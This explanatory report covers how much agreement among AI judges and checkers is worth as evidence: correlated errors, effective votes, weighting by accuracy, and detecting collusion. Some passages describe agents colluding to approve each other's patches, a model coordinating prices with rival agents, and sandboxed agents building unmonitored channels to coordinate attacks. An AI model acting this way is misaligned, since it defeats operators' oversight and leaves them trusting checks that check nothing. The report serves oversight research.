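# Weighting evidence and detecting collusion among AI models that check each other

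## Why agreement between models is hard to interpret

Operators of AI systems often put the same question to several models and treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right. A panel is a set of models that each answer or judge the same item, and whose outputs the system combines into one verdict. Suppose all five models on a panel approve the claim "this patch closes the security hole". Before shipping the patch, the operator has to decide how strongly the five approvals support the claim. That depends on how accurate each model is and on why they agree. The operator can measure accuracy if there is an answer key, a set of items with known correct answers, but it is much harder to find out why the models agree.

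Models already judge each other in many settings. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying reward signals (the scores that a model learns to raise during training) and monitoring deployed systems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes panels of judges as common in companies' evaluation pipelines. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), judges with written rubrics have also extended reward-based training to tasks that no program can check. In some systems, the agents form a committee and exchange messages before they decide. In all these settings, disagreement can prompt further review, but agreement is usually accepted whether the models are all right or all wrong.

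### From votes to odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. A model that judges both true and false claims correctly 80% of the time approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so one approval from it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

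For five approvals the operator needs the probability of all five occurring together. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right result only under conditional independence: once you know the correct answer, one model's answer tells you nothing more about another's. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, writes the condition as a product. For votes V1 to V5 and a true state T,

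P(V1, …, V5 | T) = P(V1 | T) × … × P(V5 | T)

Models that err independently can still agree most of the time, because accurate models usually give the same correct answer. Independence rules out agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce, such as errors that cluster on the same items.

If the five models meet the condition, their approvals multiply the odds by 4^5 = 1,024. An operator who started at even odds should now put the probability that the claim is true at 99.9%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula for even starting odds: a unanimous panel of K independent models, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, is correct with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). But if only one in a hundred claims of this type is true, the same five approvals bring the odds to about 10 to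 1, a probability of 91%.

Suppose the panel is instead five copies of one model that always return the same output for the same input. The vote is still five to zero, but only the first approval multiplies the odds by 4. The other four add nothing because they were bound to follow. An operator who began at even odds should therefore end at 80%, and one who began at 1% should end at about 4%.

Real systems are often close to this second case, because they sample one model repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer. Ding examined 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

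### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, who was thinking about juries and assemblies. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

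For a panel of M voters, with M odd, the probability of a correct majority is a binomial sum:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k), for k from (M + 1)/2 to M

Here C(M, k) counts the ways to pick which k voters are right. With five voters at 80%, the terms for three, four and five correct votes are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94.2%. This is lower than the 99.9% for a unanimous panel because it averages over every possible split of the vote. A 4–1 majority multiplies the odds by 4^3 = 64, while a 3–2 majority multiplies them by only 4, the same as one model on its own.

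Both main conditions can fail. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A failure of independence is harder to notice, because voters can violate it without meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods, are enough to correlate votes. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other voters are more likely to have been misled too.

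*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses a majority vote among three versions of a classifier for speakers at city council meetings, all running on the same underlying model. The versions have accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If they were independent, the majority vote would be about 94% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 87.7%, one point above the best single version. A larger and more varied panel also fell short of what independence would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, where independence predicted 99.99%.

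The jurors' errors may well be independent once we take as given everything they all saw, including the common causes of their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of those shared facts will be misleading, and that each voter is probably wrong in such cases. Rescuing the theorem's independence assumption in this way therefore makes it implausible that each voter has a better-than-even chance of being right in every kind of case, which the theorem also assumes.

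A made-up panel shows how large this effect can be. One item in eight is misleading, and each model gets those items right only 10% of the time. Each model gets the other items right 90% of the time, so average accuracy is still 80%. Within each type of item the models err independently, yet five matching votes now multiply the odds that the shared answer is correct by only about 7. Adding models never raises that figure above 7, because when a large panel agrees unanimously on a misleading item, it is almost always wrong. Majority accuracy is 86.9% with five models and can never exceed 87.5%.

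### Four causes of agreement

The simplest cause of agreement is that each model's verdict depended on whether the claim was true. For example, five models check the claim that 17 × 23 = 391, and each does the multiplication and approves. The figure of 1,024 applies here, provided that any mistakes in the arithmetic would have been independent.

Models can also share a flaw from training. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes problems on which every model in a panel gave the same wrong answer. On a chemistry question about enthalpy of formation, the models all followed the convention of reporting the value per mole, which was wrong in that case, without having copied one another. Ding lists other possible causes of such agreement, including a memorised shortcut and a habit of favouring an option because of its position in the list. That position is a shared cue, a feature that several models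 can base their answers on, whether or not it bears on the truth.

The cues that models share can come from their input as well as from habits learned in training. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a common feed of information and accepted a rumour by majority vote more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the result. The agents sometimes gave different explanations that all rested on the same unverified connection, which made their reports look more independent than they were.

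Models can also agree because the second sees the first's verdict in the conversation and repeats it. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model of this copying, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so voters who follow the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25. With five voters who are each right 80% of the time, that is enough to cut the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote from 1,024 to about 30, because when the leader is wrong, the voters who follow it are wrong too.

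Finally, the models may have coordinated toward a goal of their own. For example, five coding agents might agree to approve one another's patches so that all of them finish sooner. They would then approve working and broken patches alike, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and their approvals would be no evidence that a patch works. AI agents have coordinated in similar ways without being asked to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked."

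### What counts as collusion

Collusion is coordination by some of the models toward a goal of their own that the system's operator did not set and would not approve. The models that take part form a coalition. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a subset of agents coordinates to steer the system away from its intended objective while still taking part in the common task. Models that share a flaw are not colluding, because they have not coordinated. A model that repeats another model's answer has usually just taken a shortcut. Agents that divide up work as instructed do coordinate, but toward the operator's goal.

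Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, count behavior as collusion only if the agents communicate and then take actions that the operator or another outside party regards as harmful. They do not require intent or benefit to the agents, because it is unclear whether language models have coherent interests. Their motivating case is a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents confined to isolated environments built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party.

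Rose and colleagues would also like to require that the communication caused the harmful action. Checking this means rerunning events without the message, which a monitor often cannot do, so they accept a correlation between the communication and the action instead. They also count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so a model that imitates a harmful action could meet the definition, which makes copying hard to distinguish from colluding.

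The votes alone do not show why models agree. Five models may all approve a claim because they calculated the answer, shared a misconception, copied or conspired, and the votes look the same in each case. Gorbett and colleagues prove for pairs of models that switching which of two opposite claims is true changes no observed vote. The operator therefore has to weigh the possible causes against each other, and even a small chance of collusion makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the five models are colluding and would approve anything, and a 99% chance that they are independent and each 80% accurate. Unanimous approval then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 32, instead of by 1,024 if the models were certain to be independent, because nearly all unanimous approvals of false claims come from collusion. Sasahara and colleagues connect this effect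 to the "paradox of unanimity", in which allowing for a systematic failure makes overwhelming agreement less reassuring.

### Measures of shared error and detection

To interpret agreement, researchers look at patterns over many items, at what the models wrote and did, or at their internal workings. The basic measure of these patterns is error correlation. Each model is scored 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and the error correlation is the ordinary correlation between two models' scores. If two models each err on 20% of items, they will both be wrong on 4% of items when the correlation is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. Two or more models are in false agreement when they accept the same false claim.

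A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. One simple method is to subtract the average activation for false claims from the average for true claims. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new claim by how far its activation lies along that direction. With other training examples, researchers can use the same technique to look for signs of deception or collusion.

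Describing a detector that raises flags takes at least two numbers, its recall (the share of real cases it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of honest cases it flags). Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both. Bayes' rule applies to flags as it does to votes, so a flag multiplies the odds of collusion by recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and one run in a hundred involves collusion. A flag then multiplies the odds of collusion by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99, so about 85% of flagged runs are honest.

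AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half, as in the formula in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a detector can score close to 1 and still miss most real cases if its threshold is badly chosen.

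## How often models make the same mistakes

How often two models fall into false agreement depends on how often each model errs and on how far their errors overlap.

### The false-agreement formula

Gorbett and colleagues combine the two factors in a formula that follows from the definition of correlation. Take only the false claims in a test set, where a model errs by accepting. Write E1 and E2 for the two models' error scores (1 or 0) on a claim, and p1 and p2 for the shares of false claims that each accepts. The product E1 × E2 equals 1 only when both models accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate. Subtracting p1 × p2 from that average gives the covariance of E1 and E2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)), gives the error correlation ρ. Rearranged:

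false agreement = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The total cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because two models cannot jointly accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.28 adds 0.28 × 0.300 × 0.218, or 1.8 percentage points, so both accept about 2.3%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model repeats every error the better one makes. With independent errors, the weaker model disagrees with 90% of the better model's errors, which exposes them. That share falls to 53% at a correlation of 0.28, and to zero when the weaker model repeats every error.

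Gorbett and colleagues measured the 0.28 average across pairs of 15 open-weight models from five families, on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" (the text verdict) and from a probe on its activations. After they matched how often the two methods accepted claims, pairs of text verdicts were in false agreement on 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes on 9.1%. Most of that improvement came from the formula's chance term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims and made fewer errors, but their errors were no more independent than those of the text verdicts.

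### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of votes, which is how many independent models would carry as much information as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose k models each err with probability p, and every pair of error scores has correlation φ (the same quantity as ρ above). The panel's average error score then has variance p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. With n independent models the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

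effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The result is k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes, whatever its size.

Kohli applied this to nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from the ChaosNLI dataset, where 100 human annotators labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the mean correlation between pairs was 0.391. The effective number of votes was therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five of the judges would have given 1.96 effective votes on average.

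To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel of the same judges with independent errors. Kohli first sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the annotators disagreed, and then tallied how often each judge gave each answer at each level when a given label was correct. The simulation drew every judge's vote separately from these tallies, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority. The simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time and the real one 72.0%, a shortfall of 22 points. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the shortfalls were 14.0 and 7.6 points.

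The simulated judges already do worse on items the annotators found harder, so that kind of difficulty cannot account for these gaps. But three difficulty levels are a coarse measure, and some items may be hard for models for reasons that did not affect people. Dividing the main set into ten levels instead of three raised the share of the gap explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). All nine were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same answer. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The annotators were divided on most of those 51, so some of the "correct" labels are open to dispute. However, the effective number of votes was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

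Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, raised the mean correlation to 0.456, lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli interprets this as a sign that the models reason alike and so make the same errors. Human annotators were more independent, with ten labels sampled from them equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Kohli also tried several ways of weighting the judges, with little gain.

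Adding judges did not help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on items from the same three ChaosNLI sources and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the count depends on what the panel is for. For reproducing the spread of human opinion on each item, the 32 judges do as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen annotators. Measuring how varied the judges' deviations from the human labels are gives 4.2 to 6.5, but a panel with varied deviations can still match human opinion poorly.

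### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Two models that are both wrong about a yes/no claim must have given the same answer. When there are more options, they can give different wrong answers, and the operator can tell from their disagreement that at least one is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, about 14,000 questions) and one from HuggingFace (349 models, about 12,000 questions). If wrong models chose at random among the incorrect options, they would agree a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%.

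Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agree most. Sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, was associated with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the regression accounted for developer and architecture. On Helm, accuracy was a stronger predictor than a shared developer. Each standard deviation of accuracy in either model was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, with a further increase when both models were accurate.

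The random baseline makes these rates look somewhat more surprising than they are. It assumes that all incorrect options are equally tempting, but many questions have one especially plausible wrong answer that would attract models even if they had nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating each pair's chance agreement from the wrong answers that all the other models gave to the same questions. However, shared errors caused by a tempting option harm an operator who relies on the vote as much as those caused by any other shared flaw.

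Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and also uses the models' probabilities. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

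expected agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) × average of 1/(n − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models put on the correct option, and n is the number of options per question. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and identical, fully confident models score 1. For example, two fully confident models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46.

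Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise mainly because strong models err only on the hardest questions. Errors in the answer key could contribute to the trend, since two accurate models that both give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question are counted as sharing a mistake.

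Similarity also distorts how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues directly observed the mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it makes the same mistake itself. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

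### When every model fails at once

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a panel's majority is right. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation is then 0.25 for every pair, and the effective number of votes is 2. If the 8 questions are the same for every pair, the majority is wrong on only those 8 and right on 92. If each pair instead has a different 8, all three models are never wrong together, but two wrong models outvote the correct one on 24 questions. The majority is then right on only 76, fewer than the 80 each model gets right alone.

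Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β, because it has no correct answer to pick when every model is wrong. This limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer.

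Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. β is therefore 5.2% and the limit on accuracy is 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. The estimate of β is uncertain because it is based on only 17 shared failures, and its 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted a β of only 2.3%. Predictions from pairwise correlations are exact for panels of two, but they underestimate β by more as the panel grows. Chen attributes this to problems that all the models fail together, which pairwise correlations cannot represent.

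A low β raises the limit, but a majority vote may fall far below it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

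Comparing the majority with the best model is a harsh test, because the operator can't tell which model is best without an answer key. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the majority beat 11 of them. Counting every vote equally also lets weaker models outvote stronger ones, which lowers the result even when their errors are uncorrelated. But 15 independent models with that average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so most of the gap between 84.3% and the limit comes from shared errors.

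Chen found a similar penalty in small panels. Across all 455 ways of choosing three models from a pool of 15, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard question set and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

### Mixing model families

Kim and colleagues' regression and Chen's data give limited support to the common advice that a checker should come from a different developer than the model it checks. In Chen's data, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on the easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones. In Kohli's panel the difference was about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven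 families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges made mistakes on the same hard items.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether following the advice to pair models from different families reduces false agreement. With the simpler of their two probes, which uses the difference between average activations, pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other probe, a logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

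The formula explains why so little changed. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, with 4 points coming from chance and 5.8 from the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this false agreement to 8.2%, since the chance term doesn't change. But if the model from the other family is also less accurate and accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement returns to 9.8%. Lowering both models' error rates to 17%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would have reduced false agreement to 8.0%.

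Differences in accuracy affected the comparison. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the analysis on the three larger families, where within-family and cross-family pairs had nearly the same error rates. With the simpler probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% and false agreement again fell by about one point. With logistic regression it stayed at 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns far more from measuring particular pairs than from looking at who made the models.

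*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking helped most when its errors were least like those of the judge it replaced. The gain was 10.0 points for the least similar combination and 3.0 points for the most similar. The experiment covered only six set-ups and two judges.

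Using different models can still improve accuracy. Chen compared repeated samples from the best model with single answers from several models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated samples and 0.42 among the different models. With three answers per group, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, although the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on mathematics problems. According to *LLMs as a Jury*, mixing should help when models err independently on problems with many possible answers, because votes for wrong answers are scattered while votes for the correct answer add up.

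Some methods look for diversity in models' behaviour instead of their brand. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than apart. Texts with a common structure compress well together. They then removed the part of the effect that the texts' length and mix of characters would explain. The resulting score measures how differently two models write, and it needs no answer key for the task at hand. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average correlation about −0.2). Five-model panels chosen for high diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar accuracy.

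An operator with an answer key can look for redundant judges directly. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. The best replacements were individually weaker, ranking between 15th and 32nd of 32, but they made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

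### Other tasks and newer models

Most of these measurements come from yes/no, multiple-choice or other classification tasks, and the format affects how often models fail together. Chen asked graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark with and without answer options. With options, 52 models never all failed on the same question in 130 attempts. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). In a large pool, at least one model will usually pick the right option, if only by guessing, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. A panel of five models graded the free-text answers, which adds some uncertainty because graders can share errors too.

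There is less evidence from rating tasks, but the results are similar. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges rated the quality of responses. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on two datasets with human reference ratings, and 0.71 on a third with reference ratings from GPT-4. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such judges would supply about 2.0 effective votes at the first correlation and 1.4 at the second.

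Goel et al. and Kim et al. studied models available by early 2025, and stronger models have since replaced most of Kohli's panel. If more accurate models still tend to share more mistakes, newer models may overlap more. Chen's pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and still showed common failures, but no study has applied the same measure to the same items across successive generations of models. An operator can check a current panel with a fairly small test, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 to 300 items with known answers.

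## Weighting models by their record of accuracy

An operator who has tested each model against an answer key can give more weight to the votes of the better models. In Tieman and Markou's panels, the average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, and the answer with the most votes was correct 78.1% of the time. But the member with the best record on one half of the questions answered 84.7% of the other half correctly. An operator who weights votes by such records has to decide how much more a better model's vote should count.

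### The log-odds weight

The weight follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly with probability x, whichever answer is the right one. Its "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by x/(1 − x), and its "no" divides them by the same factor. Under conditional independence the operator can multiply all the models' factors together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

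log-odds of yes = starting log-odds + sum of ln(x/(1 − x)) over the models that said yes − the same sum over the models that said no

The term ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the model's accuracy, is the model's log-odds weight. It is 0 for a model that guesses at random, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

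Three models with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the strong model answers yes and the other two answer no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of yes, so the strong model is right in 80% of such splits. An equal vote would follow the weaker pair in these splits and would be right on 79.2% of all questions, compared with 90% for the weighted vote. Six 60% models would have to agree to outvote the strong one.

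For questions with K options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, first shuffle the order of the options at random. After the shuffle a wrong answer is equally likely to carry any of the wrong labels, so each has probability (1 − x)/(K − 1). A vote for an option therefore multiplies its odds against any other option by x divided by that figure, and the weight is

ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x))

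With two options, the weights are the same as before. With four, the weights in the example rise to 3.30, 1.50 and 1.50. The strong model still narrowly outvotes the other two, but it is now right in only about 55% of such splits. With ten options, the two weaker models outvote the strong one, because models that err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer.

Ai and colleagues prove that, as long as conditional independence holds, no other rule using the same answers and accuracies is right more often than the weighted vote. This is because the option with the highest total weight is also the most probable. If all the models are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain majority vote. The weighted vote beats each individual model unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, as in the 90/60/60 panel with two options.

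A single accuracy figure can hide a difference in how much evidence a model's "yes" and "no" provide. Suppose a checker approves 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, which makes it 80% accurate on an even mix. Its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 3 (a weight of 1.10), while its rejection divides them by 7 (a weight of 1.95). An operator who gave both a weight of 1.39, based on the 80% accuracy, would trust its approvals too much.

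High weights are also sensitive to small samples. The formula gives an infinite weight to a model that gets 20 out of 20 test items right. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure reduces this to ln(21), or 3.04. A short answer key can still be useful for a large panel. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a limited set of labels usually helps more when the operator uses it to learn how every judge's verdicts relate to the truth than when the operator uses it to keep only the few most accurate judges.

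*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses a simpler weight. The system's owner periodically inserts items with known answers and sets each agent's trust to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that is right 80% of the time gets 0.64. As vote weights, these scores would make a 90% model count 2.25 times as much as a 60% model, compared with 5.4 times under log-odds weights. They would also give a weight of 0.25 to a model that does no better than a coin flip.

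### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often there is no answer key, and the operator has only the models' answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and the models' error rates together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two alternating calculations, which in practice run as follows:

1. Guess the answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
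2. For each model, tabulate how often it gives each answer when the guessed answer is yes, when it is no, and so on.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item. Multiply how common that answer is overall by the probabilities, read from the tables, of the responses the models gave.
4. Go back to step 2, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

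The 90/60/60 panel shows how the method can correct a bad start. In a simplified version with one accuracy per model, the first majority vote gives estimated accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%. With these estimates, the weaker pair still outvotes the strong model when both disagree with it, but with only 69% confidence. The method therefore counts those items fractionally, which lowers the next estimates to 78%, 70% and 70%. The gap in weights keeps widening, and after four more rounds the strong model outvotes the other two. With enough items, the estimates settle at the true 90%, 60% and 60%.

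The models' accuracies can be calculated from how often they agree with each other, without knowing the correct answers. If two models answer yes/no questions independently with accuracies x and y, they agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2x − 1)(2y − 1). In the example, the strong model agrees with each weaker one 58% of the time, and the weaker two agree with each other 52% of the time, so the products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2x − 1 for the strong model, so its accuracy x is 0.9.

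But x could equally be 0.1, since the square root can be negative. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same votes. Ai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every model does at least as well as guessing, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses whichever labelling agrees better with the majority. The arithmetic also works only if agreement comes from accuracy. If the two weaker models were copies of each other, it would rate them 100% accurate and the strong model 58%.

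The single agreement rate between two models is not enough to determine both of their unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two language-model classifiers and started the estimates from 400 human-labelled items.

Ai and colleagues estimate the models' accuracies directly from how their answers predict each other. For each pair of models, they count how often one gives a particular answer, given the other's answer. They then find the accuracies that best reproduce these frequencies and put those accuracies into the log-odds formula.

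Small samples are a problem for Dawid–Skene, particularly on rating scales. On a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this by treating the scale as ordered. Each judge has one reliability parameter, which measures how sharply its ratings rise with quality, and four thresholds, which capture how lenient it is. Ahn compared the methods on 100 random panels of five judges, using the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings:

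| Method | Summaries, 50 items | Summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 items | Dialogue, all 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than ignoring reliability. AGORA did better than the mean throughout, but only slightly, and Ahn notes that it inherits any bias all the judges share.

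### The surprisingly popular rule and its inverse

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average the group predicted that 75% would. "No" has 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct. The rule works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, while those who make the mistake don't expect much disagreement.

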